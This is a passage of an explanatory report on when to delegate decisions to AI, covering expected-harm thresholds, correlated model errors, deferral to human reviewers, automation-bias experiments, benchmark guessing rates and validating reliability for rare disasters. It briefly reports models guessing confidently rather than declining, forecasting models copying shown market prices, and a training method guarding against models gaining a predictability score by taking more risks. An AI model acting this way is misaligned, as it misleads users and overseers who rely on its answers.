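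The relative harm of misses and false alarms also determines whether a human reviewer is worth consulting. Suppose a hospital treats a condition when its probability exceeds 50 per cent. The AI gives 30 per cent, and a radiologist's opinion raises this to 40. The estimate has improved, but the patient still goes untreated. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists, who had judged 500 images for five conditions. When misses and false alarms were counted as equally harmful, review tended to be most useful in the cases where the radiologists added the most information. When a false alarm was counted as five times as harmful as a miss, the treatment threshold p* rose to 5/6 and review became almost useless. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion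 would have left the action unchanged about 97 per cent of the time.

### Where the model breaks

Expected harm is an average. It is a good guide when there are many decisions and no single loss is ruinous, but some losses are final. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. The formula can represent such a disaster with a very large K. But if K is 10 billion and the harm from delay is still 5,000, delegation reduces expected harm only if the AI's error rate exceeds the human's by less than 1 in 2 million, a difference too small to measure from an ordinary track record.

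Even ordinary error rates are hard to measure precisely. In the example where an error costs 200,000, delegation is no longer worthwhile once the AI's error rate passes 3.5 per cent. Distinguishing a rate of 3 per cent from one of 3.5 per cent takes roughly 4,500 checked cases, and the rate may change during the checking. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a fraud-screening program could act alone only while recent audits showed that its risk was low enough. On one set of transactions, it could act alone 25.4 per cent of the time if audit results arrived immediately, and 2.9 per cent if they arrived seven periods late.

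Errors also come in clusters, which a single error rate doesn't show. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit may mislead it again. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) predicted later errors better in two sets of agent records when they took recent errors into account. Their analysis is exploratory, but it suggests that a mistake is a good reason for a person to take over for a while.

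If unreviewed errors spread, full autonomy can be a bad choice even when each error is cheap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one and β a measure of how much errors spread. The expected cost per action is

(1 − a)c + a·h(1 + βa)

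Without spreading, β is zero and the best policy is to review every action if h is above c and none otherwise. With spreading, the best policy can be to review only some actions, leaving a share a = (c − h) / (2βh) unreviewed. In an example where h is a third of c, that share is 78 per cent.

An opponent can raise the error rate on purpose. Suppose he discovers what the 3 per cent of cases the AI gets wrong have in common, and makes a tenth of all cases look like them. The AI now gets all of that tenth wrong and 3 per cent of the rest, for an error rate of 12.7 per cent. If each error costs 200,000, the expected cost of delegation rises from 6,000 to 25,400. Human review still costs 7,000 if the trick doesn't fool people.

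### Ten agencies, one model

The formula also treats each institution in isolation. If ten emergency agencies each get 1 per cent of decisions wrong, their errors might be unrelated because they use separate systems, or they might fail together because they all use the same model.

| Agencies that fail at once | Unrelated errors | Same error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 99% |
| Exactly one | 9.1% | 0% |
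| Two or more | 0.4% | 1% |
| All ten | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

If ten agencies each have a 1 per cent chance of failure, the expected number of failures is 0.1 whether they share a model or use models that fail independently. Sharing a model therefore makes no difference if each failure does the same harm. But agencies often rely on their neighbours when something goes wrong, and a neighbour with the same model will have made the same mistake. If harm grows with the square of the number of agencies that fail at once, the shared model causes about nine times as much expected harm. The shared model is safer if all ten agencies hold copies of one secret and a single leak exposes it, because the chance of any failure is 1 per cent instead of 9.6 per cent.

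Using AI models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although some answers had probably leaked into the training data.

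*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) disputes how to read such figures, because the apparent excess of agreement can nearly vanish with a different baseline. For example, if some questions are hard for everyone, models with nothing in common will fail on the same ones. The baseline matters for explaining why models agree, but an emergency planner needs to know how often all ten agencies would fail together, whatever the reason, and how this compares with ten human teams, who may also have learned from the same textbooks.

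The agencies may have no reason to fix the problem themselves. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of that gap is fair, because every firm has reason to reject a weak applicant, but some of it comes from shared mistakes.

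### Dividing decisions between people and AI

An institution can let the program act only when its confidence is above a set level and send the other cases to a person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which testers set limits in advance, including on how many cases people can review. If no confidence level meets every limit, the program isn't allowed to act alone, and nobody may lower the level after seeing the test errors.

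In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tried several ways of dividing decisions between a program and an expert on the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. The program used weather and flow data to predict which days would be too warm. The researchers assigned illustrative penalties of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. If the expert is always right, the program should hand a "safe" prediction to the expert when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 per cent, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33 per cent.

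Over 1,208 test days, a simple rule that sent low-confidence predictions to an expert for review had an average loss of 0.416 a day and used the expert on 31 per cent of days. The program acting alone, with a threshold adjusted for the losses, averaged 0.596. Expert review every day would have averaged 1, even if the expert made no mistakes.

More sophisticated methods learn when to ask a person. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes "learning to defer", in which an algorithm gives each case either to the model or to a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that when all errors are equally bad, the ideal rule is to give a case to the person if they are more likely than the model to be right. On the Columbia River, however, two adapted versions of learning to defer had daily costs of 1.048 and 1.310, both higher than the cost of faultless review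 every day. Yu and colleagues' learned method ranked risky cases slightly better than the simple confidence rule, but its daily cost was 0.567. It had fewer than 1,200 past cases to learn from, and the program had been wrong in only 8 per cent of them.

Both approaches depend on the reviewer. Yu and colleagues show that sending a group of cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases, which are usually the hard ones. When they moved the program to ten other river stations, a safety check flagged every case as unfamiliar and sent it for review. Reviewing every case was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only if the reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time.

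Letting either the person or the model decide alone can waste the information the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an artificial example in which the machine has one clue, the expert has another and the answer depends on both. Even a perfect choice of who decides can't make up for the missing clue. Similarly, a doctor who knows a patient's history may need to combine it with a program's reading of the scan.

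A Swedish randomised trial of breast screening, with 105,934 women, tested a more cautious division of work between AI and radiologists. A radiologist read every mammogram, and AI risk scores determined whether a second one did too, while the comparison group had two readers throughout. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and did equally well at clearing healthy women (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was within the trial's limit. Lund University reports that AI reduced reading work by 44 per cent. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work.

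When there is no time for review, people can approve an action in advance. *Niger activates its anticipatory action framework as flood risks rise* (Larsen, 2026) reports that when the Niger River at Niamey passed an agreed level in January 2026, a UN fund immediately released $5 million for flood preparations. The government and aid agencies had already agreed on what to do. Aid organisations activated such plans 146 times in 2025, according to *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (Anticipation Hub, 2026). In Niger the trigger was a measured water level, but an AI forecast could serve the same purpose. People make the value judgement when they set the trigger, and the budget limits how much money a false alarm can waste.

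Advance approval is safest for acts that people can undo. The fighter jet's automatic climb lasts only moments, and Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it. Being able to undo an act lowers K, so delegation can reduce expected harm even when the program is fairly inaccurate. If a mistake costs 10,000 instead of 200,000, the AI that errs 3 per cent of the time has an expected cost of 300, while human review costs 5,100. The same reasoning supports letting a network defence program briefly disconnect a suspicious laptop. Disconnecting every computer in a hospital is much harder to undo, so the approval should limit how many times the program can act before a person checks.

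## How well do people match their trust to an AI's reliability?

Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if the person can tell when the program is wrong. People can rely on a program too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called "misuse" in *Humans and Automation*, or too little, which they called "disuse". Researchers now usually call these overreliance and underreliance. Lee and See (2004) give examples of both in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

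Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. A nurse who distrusts an alarm may still respond to it every time because the hospital requires it. But when a system is too complex to understand fully, trust strongly affects whether people rely on it. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's reliability, and it can be good on average but poor in particular cases. For example, a forecaster who has the same moderate trust in a hurricane model's predictions of track and wind speed may trust it too little on track and too much on wind speed.

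Automation bias is a form of overreliance. It includes both accepting a trusted machine's output and missing what the machine fails to flag. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that this bias can occur even when other information contradicts the system.

### Measuring reliance

In a typical experiment, people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and then decide whether to change their own. Researchers can learn little about reliance when the two answers already agree, so they look at disagreements. They count how often people accept the AI's advice when it is right, and how often people reject it when it is wrong.

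In the earlier example, the machine is right 95 per cent of the time and the person 70 per cent. They disagree on 320 of 1,000 questions, and the machine is right on 285 of these. Both are right on another 665.

| What the person does when the machine disagrees | Right advice accepted (of 285) | Wrong advice rejected (of 35) | Final answers right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all advice | 0 | 35 | 700 |
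| Accepts half of it at random | 142 | 18 | 825 |
| Accepts 80% of right advice, rejects 80% of wrong advice | 228 | 28 | 921 |
| Accepts all advice | 285 | 0 | 950 |
| Accepts 95% of right advice, rejects 80% of wrong advice | 271 | 28 | 964 |

Someone who chooses correctly in 80 per cent of disagreements with the AI has real skill, yet gets fewer answers right than someone who always accepts its advice, because right advice is about eight times as common as wrong advice. Even a person who rejected all the wrong advice would have to accept about 88 per cent of the right advice to match the AI's accuracy.

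When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the weight people give to advice. They divide the distance a person moves towards the advice by the distance between the advice and the person's first guess. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 158 has given the advice a weight of 8/20, or 40 per cent. The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are and how far their errors overlap, so 40 per cent may be too high or too low.

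### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularised the term "algorithm aversion" in a paper of that name. In five experiments, people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, on matters such as how well business students would do. Before choosing, each participant watched the model, the person, both or neither make forecasts. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. The researchers found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

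*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people can rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from other people. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved their guess about 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when they thought it came from people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. In another experiment, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

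The two papers are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they were mostly comparing it with other advisers rather than themselves. They could also prefer the algorithm to other people and still rely on it too little. The experiments suggest that people start out fairly willing to take an algorithm's advice but become less willing once they see it make mistakes or have an opinion of their own to defend. Both papers used simple algorithms or advice that was only labelled as algorithmic, so we can't infer much from them about how people respond to a chatbot that argues for its answers.

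### Nine countries, one aircraft task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied reliance in a military setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, a distinction that Patriot missile systems failed to make in two fatal accidents in 2003. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could switch their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

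People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

These rates understate how much the advice mattered. There were only two possible answers and about half of the advice was wrong, so it should have contradicted people's own answers in only about half of the rounds. If hardly anyone switched away from an answer that matched the AI's advice, people with a moderate background followed about half of the contrary advice, and those with the most background followed about a third.

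A high switching rate doesn't necessarily show automation bias, however, because the main measure counts a switch whether or not the advice was right. It could reflect gullibility or a reasonable willingness to take advice. Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 in practice, barely better than tossing a coin, and they couldn't know that the advice was no better. Many of them had good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser.

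An appendix compares switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one, which comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of helpful switches rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. Knowing more about AI may have helped them decide when to switch, but a group that made more mistakes at first would also have had more to correct.

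Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, which is the best evidence that trust was poorly calibrated. People with below-average trust in AI paid less attention to this description. Participants followed a human more often than an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but the reverse was true when it was described as still in testing.

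Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The experiment supports this only for people who already have a moderate background in AI. People with a little experience switched their answers more often than complete beginners did. The experiment also compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that any one person would change in the same way as they learned.

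### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. People with AI generally did better than people without it, so the marketing site Martech Zone is mistaken in reporting that the combination did worse than either alone.

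Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was better at the task alone. When spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and people using the AI 69 per cent. In *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, Clark (2024) concludes from such cases that people who are bad at a task are also bad at supervising an AI that does it. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, AI alone 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing the AI's mistakes. MIT Sloan adds that combinations tend to work well for creating content, where a person can edit a draft instead of choosing between two answers.

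The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's language models existed. Better models could make the problem worse, because as AI overtakes people at more tasks, more of those tasks resemble the hotel reviews rather than the birds. On the other hand, most participants had little time to learn how a system behaved, while a radiologist may use the same one for years.

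A more recent experiment shows that people can also fail to get the right advice from an AI. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not use the models' correct suggestions. Newer systems have since overtaken GPT-4o, one of the models tested. A newer model might ask users better questions, but a medical exam score would not measure that.

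### What changes trust and what improves decisions

An explanation can make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies.

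People can overrely more on an AI and still make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose explanations lead the 80 per cent reviewer in the table to accept 90 per cent of the right advice but reject only 40 per cent of the wrong advice. This reviewer now makes 21 mistakes by following the machine, up from 7, but the total number of right answers rises from 921 to about 936. Whether the decisions have improved depends on whether the machine's mistakes do more harm than the person's own.

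Displaying the AI's confidence seems a more direct way to help, because it shows people which answers to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants predicted people's incomes with help from an AI, and seeing its confidence improved their trust calibration but did not make their decisions more accurate. A low confidence score is useful only if the person has a better answer, and someone who finds the same cases hard as the AI does may not have one. In a hospital or a forecasting office, a low score could at least prompt another test or a second opinion.

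The wording of an answer also conveys confidence. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, a probability that users normally don't see. People then became better at judging which answers were right. This only works if the internal confidence is informative, since a model with high confidence in a wrong answer would produce an explanation that makes the answer sound certain.

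Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose by customer satisfaction might well pick a design that does less to prevent overreliance.

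Answering first also records the person's own judgement, which an employer can use to check whether review adds anything. But people may become attached to an answer once they have given it. Everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment answered first, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so helped.

Practice with feedback teaches people about their own ability as well as the system's. People who got every practice aircraft right later switched their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. The best performers also paid more attention to how well tested the AI was, switching about 20 per cent of the time for an extensively tested AI and 16 per cent for one still in testing. People who did badly in practice switched about equally often for both. The researchers did not assign practice scores at random, so these differences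 could come from skill rather than feedback.

People also learn little about rare errors by practising on ordinary cases. If an AI errs on 3 per cent of cases, someone who practises on 50 of them has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing no errors, and may conclude that it never fails. But Dietvorst and colleagues' findings suggest that someone who does see an error may trust the AI less than it deserves. Trainers could deliberately include extra errors to show people what they look like, as long as they also explain how often such errors really happen.

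### How often models guess when they do not know

People could calibrate their trust much more easily if AI systems declined to answer questions they were likely to get wrong. Many tests discourage this. A test that credits right answers but doesn't penalise wrong ones rewards a model for attempting every question, as the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) points out. The company's own test, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 private questions, which models answer in their own words without tools such as web search.

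The company reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out right answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, partly answers 5 and declines 15. Its rate is 20/40, or 50 per cent, although only 20 per cent of all its responses were wrong. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so "guessing rate" is a better name for it.

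Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported guessing rates in late October 2026 of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's newer flagship was more likely to guess than the one before it. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55 per cent. The Claude and GPT models ran at their maximum effort setting.

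Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how each model handled all the questions. The last column does not account for partial answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate | Share of full answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 96% |
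| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 87% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5, but its answers are more reliable because it can answer more questions correctly. The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. The guessing rate becomes more important on subjects where the model can answer few questions correctly. If Fable and Carbon could each correctly answer only 20 per cent of the questions in an obscure field without guessing, and their guessing rates stayed the same, only about 30 per cent of Fable's full answers would be right, compared with about 69 per cent of Carbon's.

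A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model is knowledgeable, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test. Caution can also make a model less useful. Argon failed to give a full answer to about half of the questions, which may be acceptable for a user who has another source, but less so for one who has to decide within minutes.

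Comparisons over time also need care. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures came from an older set of questions. In October it removed the questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Companies' own figures can differ even more. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave the rate as 4.2 per cent and, within hours, as 2 per cent. These figures are so far below 51 per cent that they must measure something different. A buyer comparing models needs to know which questions the testers asked, whether the model could search the web, and what they divided the number of wrong answers by.

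## What evidence would show that an AI can be trusted with rare disasters?

People learn how far to trust a system partly by seeing it fail. A flood-warning program may run for thousands of ordinary days before a storm surge that could flood a city, so its users could go decades without learning how it performs in such a disaster.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance p of failing each test, and it passes all n tests. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If p were higher, the system would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, and call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes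 about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

Medical researchers apply this rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because a trial found no harm, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how many patients they followed.

Rare disasters provide few chances to test a warning program. If a deadly surge threatens a coast once every ten years, the program needs 300 years to face 30 of them, and even if it caught all 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, because every quiet day is a test. Ten years without a false alarm shows that the program raises one on fewer than about 1 in 1,200 quiet days. But a program that can't detect surges and never raises an alarm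 would have the same record.

Software engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, since it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years. But demonstrating it with 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion hours without such a failure (the "rule of three"), or about 340 years with the whole fleet flying day and night.

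Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Testers find the most frequent faults first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, making the program 3.6 times as reliable took nearly 12 times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the count of clean tests has to start again after each fix, as it does when a company replaces an AI model.

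### Simulations and near misses

Computers can now run millions of simulated tests overnight. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that this had eased the shortage of tests, but argued that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is right. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a simulator leaves out something that would make the system fail once in every 1,000 real cases. That doubt alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected failure rate, and running more simulated tests would not reduce it.

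A simulation also has to contain the right mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that tests of an AI system are statistically valid only if each kind of input appears about as often as it does in real use. This requirement makes it difficult to test an AI on rare disasters, because a realistic sample would contain almost none.

Statisticians can get around the shortage of data on rare disasters with importance sampling, which tests dangerous cases far more often than they occur and then scales the results back down. If extreme storms make up 1 in 10,000 cases and the system passes 3,000 simulated ones, its failure rate in such storms is below 0.1 per cent, so they add less than one in ten million to its overall failure rate. Getting the same assurance from a realistic sample would take about 30 million tests. The method works only for dangers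 that somebody has thought to include, and only if the testers know roughly how often they occur.

Near misses offer another way to learn about failures that haven't happened. If an air traffic program sometimes lets aircraft pass within 200 metres of each other, a record of those distances shows how close it comes to causing a crash. A statistician can use extreme value theory to fit a curve to the closest passes and extend it to estimate how often the distance would reach zero. This may not work for software. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a program tends to fail on a particular combination of inputs and, unlike a bridge that sags before it breaks, may give no warning. For example, a flood program that reads a missing measurement as zero could perform perfectly until the gauge washes away.

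*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) scores how close a model comes to failure on each task, then trains the model so that its scores on a few tasks accurately forecast its worst score on many. A model could meet this goal by being predictably dangerous, so the training also discourages it from improving the forecast by taking more risks. The method needs a score that rises before a failure, and someone has to design one for each kind of disaster.

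Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt methods such as accelerated testing and field monitoring to AI. They find the established principles still usable, but think new measurements and safeguards are urgently needed because AI systems are changing so quickly.

### Replaying history

Developers can also test a model on past disasters, as long as it hasn't memorised how they turned out. Telling it to ignore what it knows isn't enough. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment in which researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcome and found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores. Web searches can leak answers too, since an article that looks old may include later edits.

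A model trained only on data from before the event avoids most of this. The choice of events can still mislead, because a program that always predicted catastrophe would score well on a list of catastrophes. A fair replay must therefore include crises that did not end in disaster. History also contains a limited number of examples, so even a perfect replay of the 20 worst floods on record would provide only 20 tests.

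### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments avoid leaked answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Their human benchmark is usually superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions about politics, security and economics. The ForecastBench tournament compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. Some of these questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated from databases, including one on armed conflict. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench scores run from 0 to 100 per cent, with 50 for an uninformed guess.

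According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives overall scores that month of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for the company's own model, which placed fourth. Parity came a few months earlier than the institute had projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which put it around November 2026.

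Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also objects that some models copy the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. *The copier line* adds that the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions but counts as much as their score on 521 database questions.

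Metaculus avoids relying on old human scores by giving the same new questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
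| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest result, which Wilson (2026) published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is too close to show whether the team of professional forecasters or the team of bots was better (p = 0.935). Individual professionals took the top four places, ahead of every bot. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, although there were too few questions of each type to draw strong conclusions.

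These headline scores mix politics and security with subjects such as company sales and sport, so they don't show how AI and human forecasters compare on wars alone. On these mixed sets of questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he reverses that judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He thinks AI's main advantage is how quickly it can research a question and find out how often similar things have happened before.

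### How far does the skill carry over?

That advantage shrinks when nothing similar has happened before, and tournament organisers deliberately avoid questions about such events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the US intelligence tournaments that made superforecasters famous asked about events that experts had rated 10 to 90 per cent likely. They expect the benefit of superforecasters' methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

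Their own rough figures partly explain why. Superforecasters who set their threshold to warn of half the events that occur would also warn of 16 per cent of those that don't. If half the feared events happen, about three in four of these warnings are right. If only 1 in 1,000 happens, about one warning in 320 is right with the same skill. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more disasters.

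Ordinary scoring barely penalises mistakes about small probabilities. If an event has a true chance of 1 per cent and a forecaster says 0.1 per cent, the average Brier penalty is 0.00008. Saying 60 per cent when the truth is 50 adds a penalty of 0.01, more than 100 times as much. Yet the first mistake could matter far more, because an official who should act when the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5 per cent would do nothing. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for such cases, because it gives a large penalty to a forecaster who gave almost no chance to something that then happened. But that penalty can be applied only after the disaster. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 warning by Nassim Taleb and Tetlock that nobody had worked out how to test forecasts of probabilities below 1 per cent, and that a tournament to test them might have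 to run for centuries.

The best direct evidence on people comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted short-term events and the chance of global catastrophes by 2100. Across the 38 questions resolved so far, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on catastrophe. The more accurate forecasters might still be right about catastrophes, but they don't share a particular view of the risk, so their records don't show whom to believe.

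Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a case where language models with greater general ability were worse at forecasting extremes. They gave the models data on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly turn, such as infections in an epidemic. On 1,339 American measles outbreaks from before the vaccine, more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of +0.64 between ability and accuracy) but worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The researchers found the same reversal with COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but not with influenza or with artificial data that grew in a straight line before crashing.

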